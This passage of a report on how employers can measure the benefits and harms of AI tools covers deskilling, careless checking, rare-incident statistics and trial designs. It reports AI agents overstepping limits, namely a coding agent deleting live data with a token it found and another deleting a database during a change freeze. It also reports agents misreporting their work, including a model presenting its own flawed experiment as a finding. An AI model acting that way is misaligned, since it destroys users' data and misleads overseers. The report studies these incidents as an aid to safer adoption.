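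Some evidence suggests that AI can also improve workers' skills. The customer-support agents described earlier kept their gains during outages, so they had evidently learned from the AI's suggestions. Showing novices what an expert would say trains them in a way that silently completing the task for them does not.

An employer's usage records are unlikely to show whether AI reduces workers' immediate understanding or their lasting skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that these records come mostly from people who already have the relevant skills, and do not reveal who is learning what. Trials that do measure learning are small and mostly involve students or novices. A loss of immediate understanding has been shown, at least for one task and one older assistant, but a lasting loss of professional skill is plausible and has not been measured.

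### Skills that people lose

People may also get worse at something they already do well if AI does part of it for them. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how well experienced doctors did without AI at four Polish centres that had begun using it to highlight possible growths on the screen.

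In the three months before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 unaided examinations. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone. If the AI caused it, doctors' skills declined measurably within three months.

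But the study compared different patients before and after AI was introduced, and it had no comparison group of centres without AI. The later patients may have had fewer growths. The centres were also much busier in the second period, with 1,382 examinations including those that used AI, so tired or hurried doctors could have missed more. The study is a good reason to test for lost skills, but it does not establish that AI caused the decline or that the decline lasted.

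### Less careful checking

Checking takes time, and it seems less worthwhile when the last hundred outputs were all correct. If a share p of a tool's outputs contain an error, and people catch a share d of those errors, the share of outputs with an error that gets through is:

p × (1 − d)

Suppose a tool makes errors in 10% of its outputs and staff catch 90% of them, so 1% of outputs go out wrong. If a better version makes errors in only 2% of outputs, but staff relax and catch only 40%, 1.2% go out wrong, which is slightly worse. If staff still caught 60%, the figure would be 0.8% and the upgrade would have helped. The upgrade does harm only when the share of errors staff miss grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks.

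In an experiment reported in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022), 181 professional recruiters assessed job applications with AI recommendations of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI put in less time and effort, and were less accurate, than those with the worse, visibly imperfect one.

Rare errors are hard to spot even when people are looking for them. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered pictures. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. This was a laboratory task without AI, but someone reading hundreds of mostly correct summaries faces a similar problem.

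An older experiment on automation suggests a partial remedy. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people supervise an automatic monitoring system while doing other tasks. The participants missed far more of the system's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. They did well when supervising the system was their only job. An office worker who checks AI output between meetings is closer to the participants who had other tasks.

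There is less evidence from real workplaces. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), an interview and observation study of 15 software engineers, found that they now think about security mainly when they review code rather than when they write it. Years of experience did not reliably predict how well they handled security. Careful review therefore matters more, but a sample this small cannot show how often engineers fail to review carefully. *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure.

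Experiments provide good evidence that people come to check AI output less carefully, and this can happen within a single session. In an office it may take months, so a pilot would mostly cover the period when staff are still suspicious of the output.

### What better models may change

Better models should reduce the harms from bad output. Sun and colleagues note that newer models write fewer security flaws than older ones, though they still copy flaws. Agents already make nearly half of the bug fixes to agents' code, so cleanup may get easier. Complexity may also matter less if agents can work with code that people find hard to follow, and the Cursor study's researchers acknowledge that its complexity score was designed for human readers. These improvements don't help much when an agent fails and a person has to understand the program quickly.

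Harms to people's skills and attention could grow as tools improve. The developers who learned Trio without AI ran into more errors and got better at solving them, and a more capable tool would leave a learner with fewer errors to solve. Anthropic expects agents to affect learning more than its chat assistant did, though it has not tested this. Fewer errors also give staff less reason to keep checking the tool's work.

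Some lost skills will not matter. Few programmers need to remember the exact spelling of every command, especially if an AI can always supply it. But they still need to be able to find faults in unfamiliar code, because they may have to do so when the AI has got it wrong. An employer could check whether this skill declines by asking a few staff to do such a task without AI before the pilot and again a year later, and comparing them with colleagues who had not used the tool.

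## Why a short pilot misses rare and delayed harms

When a pilot ends without a serious incident, managers usually don't have enough evidence to conclude that the tool is safe. A few thousand tasks are too few to reveal a rare harm, and some harms take longer than three months to appear.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose an AI agent causes an incident, such as deleting a customer's files, in a share p of its tasks. If the tasks are independent, so that an incident in one makes an incident in another no more likely, the chance that n tasks all pass without an incident is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

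(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works well when n is above 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, some of whom claimed their keyhole operations had caused no deaths or even no complications.

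After 3,000 tasks without an incident, the upper limit on the incident rate is 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a firm running a million tasks a year would have 1,000 incidents a year, and a 3,000-task pilot of the tool would still have a one in twenty chance of recording none. For the 1,200 briefing notes in the earlier example, the limit is 1 in 400, five times the error rate assumed there.

Hospitals face the same problem when they try a new policy. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* describes a hypothetical hospital that moves low-risk heart patients to beds without heart monitors. After six months and 100 patients, none has had a cardiac arrest. By the rule of three, the risk could still be as high as 3%, which few cardiologists would find reassuring.

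The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero, so the limit is not a forecast. Drug regulators use the rule to assign a frequency to side effects that appear only after a drug is on sale, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make some effects look more common than they are. A sceptic who predicts 1,000 incidents a year from 3,000 tasks without an incident makes the same mistake of treating the limit as the expected rate.

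A firm that could not survive the incident may want more than 95% confidence. At 99%, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.6, so 3,000 tasks without an incident rule out only rates above about 1 in 650. Even one incident in 3,000 tasks is compatible with true rates from about 1 in 120,000 to 1 in 540.

### Comparing the tool with unaided staff

People delete files by mistake too, so a firm also needs to know whether the tool makes incidents more common. If p₁ is the rate without the tool and p₂ the rate with it, the number of tasks needed in each group is roughly:

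n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance test, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. To detect a rise from 1 to 2 incidents in 1,000 tasks, the firm needs about 23,500 tasks in each group. It would then expect about 24 incidents without the tool and 47 with it.

If each writer produces 40 briefing notes a month, that is about 200 writers in each group for three months, which a large department could manage. But if the incidents were ten times rarer, detecting a doubling would take ten times as many writers, or about 4,000 in all, whereas the Department for Business and Trade's entire pilot had 1,000 licences.

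### The incident rate at which a tool stops paying

For the purchase decision, a firm may only need to know whether incidents are rare enough for the tool to pay. If each task gains £5 and each incident that the tool causes costs £20,000, the break-even rate is:

£5 ÷ £20,000 = 1 in 4,000

By the rule of three, ruling out a harm rate above 1 in 4,000 with 95% confidence takes 3 × 4,000 = 12,000 tasks without a harm. A hundred people doing 40 tasks a month each would reach that number in three months.

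However, a firm that insists on no incidents would reject many good tools. A tool that averages one incident per 8,000 tasks earns £2.50 per task after incident costs, but it has a 78% chance of causing at least one incident in 12,000 tasks. After one incident, the firm would need about 19,000 tasks in total, with no second incident, to rule out a loss-making incident rate.

The number of tasks needed also grows in proportion to the cost of the incident. If an incident costs £2 million, the break-even rate is 1 in 400,000. Ruling out a higher rate would take 1.2 million tasks without an incident, which is more than most pilots will include.

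AI developers have the same difficulty when they test models, and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) lists several recent methods for estimating behaviours too rare to count directly. One is in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), who point out that a model can look safe in a small beta test and still give out dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. They estimate how likely each test request is to produce the harmful behaviour, then use the highest of these probabilities to forecast the model's behaviour over up to 1,000 times as many requests. This could help an employer who is mainly worried about what the model writes, but it would help much less with a harm that depends on the employer's own systems, such as a password left in the wrong file.

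### Harms that surface after the pilot

These sums assume that the firm finds out about an incident as soon as it happens. Many of the harms in the last section, such as security flaws, can stay hidden for months. Suppose defects take nine months on average to surface and are equally likely to surface in any month, however long they have been there, so that the delays follow an exponential distribution. A defect made t months before the end of the pilot will have surfaced by then with probability 1 − e^(−t/9). In a three-month pilot, that is 28% for work done on the first day and zero for work done on the last. If the work is spread evenly, the average is:

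1 − (9 ÷ 3) × (1 − e^(−3/9)) ≈ 0.15

The pilot team therefore sees about 15% of the defects. If the tool has caused twenty, the team will probably know of about three. Nine months after the pilot ends, almost a third of the defects will still be undetected.

A clean record is also weaker evidence when defects take time to appear. With only 15% of defects visible, 3,000 clean tasks are as reassuring as 450 would be if every defect showed immediately. The upper limit on the defect rate therefore rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 150.

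Some harms take much longer to appear than others. An error in the annual accounts may be found only during the audit, so a pilot that ends before then could miss every such error. Other harms appear much sooner. In Xia and Miller's data, agents' code needed extra bug fixes within weeks.

### Why real pilots see even less

Real tasks are not independent. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents, and looked for moments when the developer objected to what the agent had done. Patterns of problems persisted from one session to the next. A hundred tasks in one project therefore provide less information about risk than one task in each of a hundred projects.

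Some hazards exist only in certain teams. If one team in 50 keeps a password that allows live data to be deleted where an agent could find it, a pilot with ten randomly chosen teams has an 82% chance of including no such team, however many tasks each team does. Finding no hazard in ten teams is still compatible with as many as 26% of all teams having it.

Incidents also cluster in time. Fortune (2026) reported that four serious incidents hit Amazon's retail website within a week in March 2026, including one that locked shoppers out of the checkout for six hours. According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, internal documents linked a "trend of incidents" to changes made with AI help, though Amazon said only one incident had involved AI tools directly. Whatever the causes, a pilot that ended before that week would have recorded none of these incidents.

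People also tend to check a tool's output more carefully during a pilot, because volunteers may know its weaknesses and managers are watching. Once staff check less closely, more errors get through even if the tool makes no more of them than before.

Tang and colleagues found that problems became less frequent overall over time, but a growing share of them involved agents breaking explicit constraints or misreporting their own work. A pilot might therefore overstate the everyday annoyances of using an agent. However, Tang and colleagues could count only the problems that developers noticed and objected to, so some of the decline may reflect developers becoming less careful.

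A cautious firm gives an agent little access during a pilot and more once people trust it, so the pilot may miss harms that require broader access. An outage at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025 is a disputed example. The Standard, citing the Financial Times, reported that engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a customer system for 13 hours. Amazon rejects this account and blames misconfigured access controls. It says the interruption affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions and could have happened with any tool or by hand. But if access controls were the cause, a pilot with correctly restricted access would not have revealed the problem.

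People running a pilot mostly find the harms they look for. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a claim that a drug had no serious side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, in how many patients and for how long. It also warns that a general quality-of-life questionnaire cannot replace a detailed check for particular harms, and the same is true of a staff satisfaction survey in an AI pilot. Missed incidents also weaken the rule of three, which says that if a pilot records no incidents in n uses, the 95% upper limit on the incident rate is about 3/n. If the team would notice only half of all incidents, that limit doubles to about 6/n.

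Even a firm that tests for harm may miss the kind that involves no attacker. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents and similar systems. In 92 of them, something went wrong without any attacker, and 87 of those 92 caused real harm. The paper compares its registry with InjecAgent, a published security test with 1,054 cases, in all of which an attacker plants instructions for the agent to find. An agent could pass every case and still delete a database by mistake while helping a user.

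### Two deleted databases

That happened on 24 April 2026 to PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes how an agent in the code editor Cursor, running the model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment when it ran into mismatched login details. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token, which works like a password, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that the token could also delete live data. The deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings.

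The hosting company, Railway, largely agrees about how this happened. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token had the widest access Railway offers, and that Railway carried out deletion requests from programs immediately. Someone who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it. Railway later recovered all the data and extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs.

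A pilot would probably not have revealed this danger. The deletion could not have happened in a sealed copy of the system with no live tokens. In the real system, it required a login problem, an agent that responded by deleting something, and a token with permission to do so. If login problems arise in one task in 500, and the agent responds to one in 50 of them this way, one task in 25,000 ends in a deletion. A pilot of 3,000 tasks would have an 11% chance of including one. Checking what each stored token could do would have revealed the danger without running any tasks.

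In July 2025, by contrast, a trial did reveal the harm. The entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from the company Replit when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. A freeze on changes was in force at the time, and according to Kumar and colleagues, the agent had repeatedly been told not to change anything. The harm was so clear because the agent had access to live data. On a copy, the same deletion would have done almost no damage, and the trial would have revealed the risk only if the person running it had treated the loss of test data as a serious warning.

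Lemkin's experience does not show how often the agent would do this, because people whose databases survived had little reason to post about it. Public collections of incidents have the same gap. Among the 336 events in Kumar and colleagues' registry in which a generative AI agent acted, 24% involved real harm, but that share mostly reflects who publishes what, and it rises to 40% when the ten largest sources are left out. Nobody knows how many tasks agents completed safely over the same period, and successful safeguards are seldom reported. The researchers' employer sells security products for agents, but they say clearly that their data cannot provide a failure rate. A firm can use the registry to decide which incidents to look for, but not to estimate how often they will happen.

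## Trial designs that measure benefits

A pilot far too small to reveal a rare harm can still measure a benefit, because a useful tool should help with a large share of tasks. The pilot needs a fair comparison group, which an employer can form in several ways. The best choice depends on who already has the tool, how closely people work together and what the employer has to decide.

### A lottery for licences

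When more people want a tool than there are licences, an employer can allocate the licences by lottery at almost no extra cost. It takes applications, records everyone's output for a month or two, and then draws the winners. At the end of the trial, it compares all the winners with all the losers, including winners who never opened the tool. The difference estimates the effect of offering a licence to an applicant. It does not predict the effect on staff who didn't apply, and it is misleading if many losers buy their own subscriptions or have winners use the tool for them.

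How many people the lottery needs depends on how much their output varies. With the usual 5% significance test and 80% power, each group needs about:

n = 16 × (σ ÷ δ)²

σ is the standard deviation of output and δ is the smallest effect the employer wants to detect. If σ is 30% of average output and δ is 5%, each group needs 16 × 36 = 576 people. Records from before the draw can reduce this a lot, because they let analysts allow for the fact that some people always produce more than others. The saving depends on r, the correlation between a person's output before and during the trial. The number needed shrinks by a factor of 1 − r², so a correlation of 0.7 cuts it to about 290 per group.

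### Encouraging a random half of the staff

If everyone already has access, the employer can still draw lots for encouragement. It gives a random half of the staff a training session, reminders and time to practise, leaves the other half alone, and records use and output in both. Suppose 70% of the encouraged staff use the tool, compared with 20% of the rest, and the encouraged half produces 3% more. The effect of using the tool, calculated as in the Copilot trials, is then:

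3% ÷ (0.70 − 0.20) = 6%

The 6% figure describes only the half of the staff here who use the tool only when encouraged. The 20% who would use it anyway are probably keener and may gain more, and the other 30% ignore it even after the training. The figure therefore helps an employer decide whether to spend more on training and promotion, but not whether to cancel everyone's licence.

The calculation is valid only if encouragement changes output solely by changing who uses the tool. If the training also teaches people to plan their week, and this raises output by 1%, the tool accounts for only 2 of the 3 points and its true effect is 4%. The error is larger when encouragement has less effect on use. If the reminders had raised use by only 10 percentage points, the same 1% gain from planning would add 10 points to the estimate.

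Encouraging people to use a tool costs little per person, but a trial that relies on encouragement needs a large organisation. If the share of people using the tool differs by 50 percentage points between the encouraged group and the other group, the difference in their average output is only half the tool's effect on users. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people, nearly 1,200 per group instead of about 290.

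### Rolling out in random order

An employer that intends to give the tool to everyone can draw lots to decide which teams get it first. With 40 teams, for example, ten could start every two months. For the first two months, the employer compares ten teams that have the tool with thirty that are waiting, then twenty with twenty, then thirty with ten. The only drawback is the delay, and managers tend to accept waiting for the tool more readily than being refused it.

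After six months everyone has the AI tool and no comparison group remains, so this rollout schedule cannot measure a benefit that takes a year to build up. A faster rollout leaves even less time to compare workers with and without the tool, which is why the manufacturer's result in the Copilot trials was so imprecise.

Analysts also have to compare new starters only with teams that have not started yet. Suppose new starters gain 5% in their first two months, while the first wave's gain grows from 5% to 10% with practice over the same period. Measured against the first wave, the new starters appear to have gained nothing. Comparisons between waves are also a problem if a new model is released partway through, because the later teams are testing a different tool.

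### Randomising whole teams

When colleagues review or depend on each other's work, a lottery of individuals suffers from interference, so it is better to give the tool to whole teams. The price is a larger trial. People in one team share a manager, a project and deadlines, so their output tends to rise and fall together, and ten people from one team provide less information than ten from ten different teams. The number of people has to grow by a factor of:

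1 + (m − 1) × ρ

m is the size of a team and ρ is the within-team correlation, which measures how alike teammates' output is. For teams of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The lottery that needed 576 people in each group now needs about 1,100 in each, or 110 teams with the tool and 110 without.

Adding teams improves a trial's precision much more than adding people to each team. If outcomes within a team have a correlation of 0.1, a team of 50 provides about as much information as eight or nine unrelated people, and even a far larger team provides less than ten would. Randomising by team also does not contain effects that cross team boundaries, such as a change in the workload of a legal department that has to check everybody's contracts.

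*GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks* (Büchsenschuss, Koch-Bayram and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-month experiment with 316 employees in 42 teams at a European technology services firm. Some used an AI assistant customised with the firm's knowledge, while others worked as usual. If the experiment randomised whole teams and the correlation between teammates' outcomes was 0.1, the 316 employees provided about as much statistical information as 190 unrelated people.

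The people with the assistant became more central in the firm's networks, working and exchanging knowledge with more colleagues, more often. Specialists gained more than generalists as sources of knowledge, but generalists had the largest increase in completed projects. Few pilots look for effects on who talks to whom, and these effects are hard to measure cleanly. When someone with the tool starts advising a colleague without it, both gain a connection, so the difference between the groups understates the change. Completed projects are a better outcome measure than lines of code, although counting them gives small and large projects equal weight.

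### Randomising tasks

In a small firm, it may be more practical to draw lots for tasks, as METR did, so that each person works both with and without AI. Shore (2026), in *Measuring AI’s Impact on Delivery Speed*, adapts METR's method for ordinary software companies:

1. Define a way of working with AI and a way of working without it, and let people practise both.
2. Have people estimate how long each task will take before they know which way they will do it.
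3. Draw lots for each task.
4. Divide the actual time by the estimate, and compare each person's ratios with AI to the same person's ratios without it.

Suppose a team's tasks typically take 1.8 times the estimate without AI and 1.5 times with it. AI then reduces the time taken by 17% (1 − 1.5 ÷ 1.8). The team's estimates are far too low, but equally so for both sets of tasks, so the error cancels out in the comparison.

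Mixing the two kinds of task over the same weeks also helps separate AI's effect from that of other changes. Companies that introduce AI often simplify approvals and bring developers closer to business experts at the same time, and those changes speed up work by themselves. Shore advises making the same improvements to the work done without AI, so that the company does not credit the tool with the gains.

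The method takes a few minutes per task, plus whatever time AI would have saved on the half done without it. It works badly when people keep the tasks best suited to AI out of the random draw, as the developers in METR's study did. It can also miss time savings if people stretch the work to fill the time they estimated. Shore gives the example of records from the making of the video game *Star Citizen*, in which roughly one task in six took exactly as long as estimated.

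Before tasks are randomly assigned, participants should also estimate how much time AI would save on each one. METR's developers did this, which is the only reason TFD could compare the tasks where they expected AI to save the most time with the rest.

### Giving everyone the same task

In a fixed-task experiment, the employer gives everyone the same exercise, randomly assigns who has AI, and has graders mark the results. Because the employer sets the tasks, participants cannot hold any back. The experiment takes hours or days instead of months and requires little more than the participants' time. But the result depends on the exercise. At the Irish central bank, the same tool helped participants with documents but hindered them with data. An exercise also leaves out interruptions, colleagues and the freedom to take on different work.

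A fixed-task experiment can address more than one question. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports an experiment in which 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble worked on real product challenges. They were randomly assigned to work with or without AI, and either alone or with a colleague. People working alone with AI performed as well as teams without it. Randomizing only access to AI could not have shown this. The result is directly relevant to staffing projects, but it doesn't establish that an employee with AI could do without a teammate all year round.

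An experiment can also compare ways of using AI. Bojinov (2026) registered one such trial at a company, *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work*, in the American Economic Association's public registry, where researchers can declare the outcomes they will measure before they have results. The trial compares custom agents built with local knowledge, an agent built centrally, and standard Microsoft 365 Copilot. The company expected about 2,000 volunteers from a workforce of 7,000. Everyone receives training and is then randomly placed in one of four groups for a set of assigned tasks.

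The main outcome is the quality of the work, with time and delegation as secondary outcomes. This is useful because an agent cannot score well on the main measure by producing poor work quickly. With about 500 people per group, the trial should detect a difference of about 0.18 standard deviations between two groups, which is fairly small. But all participants use generative AI, so the trial will not measure the company's overall gain from AI. The trial window was 17 to 27 February 2026, too short to show how people use agents once the agents are routine. The registry entry gives no results.

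The same approach can test the effect of training, which the Copilot trials at Microsoft and Accenture could not separate from other differences between the firms. Analysis Group (2025), a consultancy, randomised its own staff to review published research either with AI alone or with AI plus guidance and training designed for the task. It called the early findings promising but published no figures with them. Participants said the guidance let them shift effort from extracting information to checking it, but this is only their impression.

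### Paying people to work without the tool

Once staff use AI every day, an employer can measure its value by temporarily taking it away. The employer offers to pay current users to work without AI for two weeks, randomly assigns volunteers to stop now or later, and compares the work the two groups finish in the first two weeks. Paying 60 people £500 each would cost £30,000, plus the lost output.

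A trial that temporarily withdraws the tool at random estimates what the firm would lose without it. This may be more than the firm gained by adopting the tool, because people have got out of practice at working without it. One developer in METR's late-2025 trial compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. People can also postpone tasks that are harder without the tool until it comes back, so the employer should set the tasks and deadlines before randomizing. The people willing to take part are probably those who need AI least, and a higher payment would bring in some of the others. But the payment people demand doesn't measure lost output, since some would want compensation simply because the work is less pleasant.

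### METR's six proposals

After developers' refusals undermined its late-2025 trial, METR proposed six alternatives, three of which are experiments. Shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay, should persuade more people to accept working without AI. Fixed tasks would prevent developers from choosing what to submit. METR could also randomise developers instead of tasks, so that each used AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but those who dislike working without AI would have more reason not to take part. The trial would also be less precise, because it would compare 57 people instead of more than 800 tasks.

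The other proposals don't use a control group. METR plans to keep collecting observational data, from public totals, such as Claude Code's share of GitHub commits (about 4% in February 2026), to detailed transcripts. Such data show how AI use spreads, but not what people would have produced without AI. METR also hopes that carefully worded questionnaires, combined with studies of how people spend their time, could be informative despite the poor record of workers' estimates. Its later survey of 349 technical workers showed that answers depend heavily on the wording.

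METR's last proposal is to keep testing what agents can do alone. Kinniment and colleagues found in November that public models succeeded about half the time on some tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. An employer can use results like these to decide which jobs to try next, but they don't measure how long its staff would spend explaining those jobs and checking the agents' work.

Unlike METR, which had to recruit volunteers from independent projects, an employer can decide who gets a new tool and when, so it can assign access by lottery or stagger the rollout.

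### When agents work in parallel

METR's developers had a timing problem when they ran agents in the background, and more careful record-keeping would not have solved it. Suppose a developer has three jobs that would each take two hours by hand. Using agents, the developer finishes all three in four hours. Each job is open for three hours and gets 40 minutes of the developer's attention.

| What the time sheet counts | Time with agents | Time by hand | Apparent effect |
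|---|---|---|---|
| Time each job was open | 9 hours | 6 hours | 50% slower |
| Attention given to each job | 2 hours | 6 hours | 67% less time |
| The whole morning | 4 hours | 6 hours | 33% less time |

Only the last line describes what the employer got for the morning's pay. Adding up the hours each task was open counts some time more than once, and counting only the developer's attention leaves out two hours of waiting and switching between jobs. Assigning tasks at random adds to the confusion, because a developer may do one task by hand while an agent does another, and the same hour then counts in both arms of the trial.

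The remedy is to randomly assign people, teams or fortnights to work with or without agents, and measure all the work finished in a period. Analysts can weight each job by an estimate of its size made before anyone knew how it would be done. If the same person alternates between fortnights with and without agents, the employer also has to fix the order of the work in advance, or people will save up jobs for the fortnights with agents. Analysing agents' transcripts, which METR (2026) lists as an alternative, also captures parallel work but tends to overstate the gain.

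### What to count

Most of these designs can use the same four outcomes:

- **Accepted work:** finished items that the customer, manager or next department agreed to use.
- **Quality:** grades from people who do not know which items involved AI.
- **Rework:** the time anyone spends correcting an item within, say, 90 days.
- **Cost:** pay, licences, usage charges and checking.

The invented figures below are for two similar ten-person teams over a month.

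| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Reports submitted | 100 | 125 |
| Reports accepted | 90 | 105 |
| Writers' pay | £40,000 | £40,000 |
| Colleagues' rework | £2,000 | £4,400 |
| AI charges | £0 | £1,500 |
| Cost per accepted report | £467 | £437 |

The team with the tool submitted 25% more reports, but only 17% more were accepted. Each accepted report cost 6% less. The tool is still worth buying if the reports are as good as before and somebody needs the extra ones.

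Tests of AI agents already use some of these measures. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, in which people compare an agent's freelance work with a paid professional's and judge whether a client would accept the agent's version. But acceptance alone is a risky target, because a busy recipient may accept almost anything. Blind grading of a random sample guards against this.

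One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work* describes a careful blind comparison of AI and human experts by OpenAI. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience designed tasks that took human experts four to seven hours on average. Other experts and AI models then did the tasks, and a third group graded the results without knowing which came from AI. In an office trial, graders may recognise AI's style, so the employer should also ask them to guess which items involved AI. If they are usually right, their grades may partly reflect their opinion of AI.

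The employer should name its main outcome before the trial. A useless tool has a 5% chance of producing a significant result on one outcome. With four unrelated outcomes, the chance of at least one such result is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%.

### Grading against the employer's own standard

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, and other employers could copy the method. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, data centre research and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help. The scoring used the standards Epoch applies to its employees, and a score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand over the task.

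*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports hand-graded results for six newer models. None met the employee standard on any task, although GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%. The two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so an employer choosing by the index would not have expected a 17-point gap. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempts. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

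A good average can hide a fault that makes the work unusable. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that in the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their text limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. High marks for tidy code or clear charts cannot make up for a false conclusion, so an employer should record both the average score and whether each piece of work was usable.

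Work that fails the standard can still save time. Suppose a task takes four hours by hand, checking an AI attempt takes half an hour, and repairing a usable attempt takes one more. If a share q of attempts can be repaired and the rest have to be redone from scratch, the average time is:

0.5 + q × 1 + (1 − q) × 4 = 4.5 − 3q

This is less than four hours if more than one attempt in six can be repaired. The calculation assumes that half an hour of checking will reveal the faults, which would be optimistic for a mistake like GPT-6 Astra's.

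Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which is a good reason to have people do the grading, even though it is slow. Epoch's scores are for AI working alone. To measure how much AI helps staff, an employer would also have to include work that people did with and without it, and remove the labels showing how each piece was produced before grading.

The test is more useful if an employer repeats it, as Epoch AI recommends. Epoch removed a basic charting task from its October round because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

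### When staff already depend on AI

Many managers will object that trials like these come too late, because their staff already rely on AI and resent losing it, and a new model may replace the one being tested before the results are ready. METR's late-2025 trial supports this objection.

Most employers have already decided whether to use AI. They now have to decide whether to buy a more expensive model, raise a spending limit or give agents to another department. In a trial of one of these changes, the control group keeps the tools it already has, so nobody has to give anything up. Shore expects many firms to compare heavy use of expensive models with light use of cheaper ones.

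A trial of this kind can cost little compared with the purchase. Suppose a firm with 500 developers is considering an agent that costs £800 a month per developer, or £4.8 million a year in total. If a developer costs £10,000 a month and output is worth what it costs, the agent has to raise output by 8% to pay for itself. The firm gives it to a random half of the developers for two months. If the agent raises output by 10%, the firm loses a net benefit of £200 a month for each developer without it, or £100,000 over the trial. If the agent raises output by only 4%, buying it for everyone would lose £2.4 million a year.

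If output varied as much as in the licence lottery and the firm had good records from before the trial, it would measure the gain to within about four percentage points. That should usually be enough to show that a gain of 4% is too small, but not to distinguish 10% from 8%. For a decision that close, the firm would have to run the trial longer or accept the uncertainty.

This reply leaves the total benefit of AI unmeasured, because measuring it requires a comparison with no AI. Results can also still go out of date. Berndt and colleagues urge firms to run structured experiments regularly, and a firm that already has its records, graders and lottery in place can test the next model in weeks. Small purchases don't justify the effort. Thirty licences at £25 a month cost £9,000 a year. A trial could easily cost more than that, and thirty people would be too few to give a useful answer.

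## Monitoring that finds harms after rollout

A firm that watches only for benefits usually learns about harms late, from a customer or an auditor. Drug makers, website operators and manufacturers have methods for finding harms sooner, and most also work for an AI tool. Several have to start before the firm introduces the tool, because afterwards nobody can measure how good the work was without it.

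### Naming the harms first

Before rolling out an AI tool, an employer can list the harms it will look for and the results that would make it stop, as researchers do before a drug trial. For each harm, the employer needs a measure, a limit, someone responsible, and an action to take when the measure passes the limit.

| Harm | Measure | Limit | Owner | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong facts in documents | Defects in a random sample | One percentage point above the rate without the tool | Head of quality | A colleague checks every document |
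| Code that needs more repair | Bug fixes within 90 days, per 1,000 lines | 20% more than for other code | Engineering manager | The agent makes only small changes |
| Careless checking | Share of planted errors that staff catch | 80% | Team leaders | A second person reviews |
| Lost skill | Scores on a task without AI | Five points below colleagues without the tool | Head of training | Regular practice without AI |
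| Deleted or leaked data | Incidents | None | Head of security | The agent loses its access that day |

Limits are much easier to agree on before the firm has paid for licences. Once everyone has the tool and likes it, managers can tolerate a defect rate that would have alarmed them months earlier. The owner also needs the power to act without asking whoever bought the tool.

A limit stated as a percentage can look stricter than it is. If 5,000 staff each write 40 documents a month, a rise of one percentage point in the defect rate means 2,000 more defective documents a month.

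### Why "no significant difference" is not evidence of safety

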